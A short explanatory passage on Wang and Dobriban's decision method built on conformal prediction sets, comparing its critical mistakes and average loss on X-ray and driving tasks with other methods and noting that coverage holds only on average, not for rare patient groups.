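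Wang and Dobriban tested their full method, which also designs the lists, on real X-rays with these penalties. With the lower penalties, it made fewer critical mistakes, such as leaving pneumonia untreated, than the method of Kiyani and colleagues, but its average loss was slightly higher. Trusting the model's probabilities gave the lowest average loss but many more critical mistakes. With the higher penalties, Kiyani and colleagues' method got much worse as α grew. Wang and Dobriban's method almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of trusting the model. In a toy driving task built from photographs of roads, their method again made fewer critical mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' method, with a similar average loss.

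The formula assumes that the list is reliable for each kind of patient, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. A method with 95% coverage might cover 98% of common cases and 68% of a rare group that makes up a tenth of all cases. For that group, the true α is 0.32, so a rule that uses 0.05 gives far too little weight to answers off the list. Wang and Dobriban suggest adding guarantees for separate groups, but someone would again have to name the groups.
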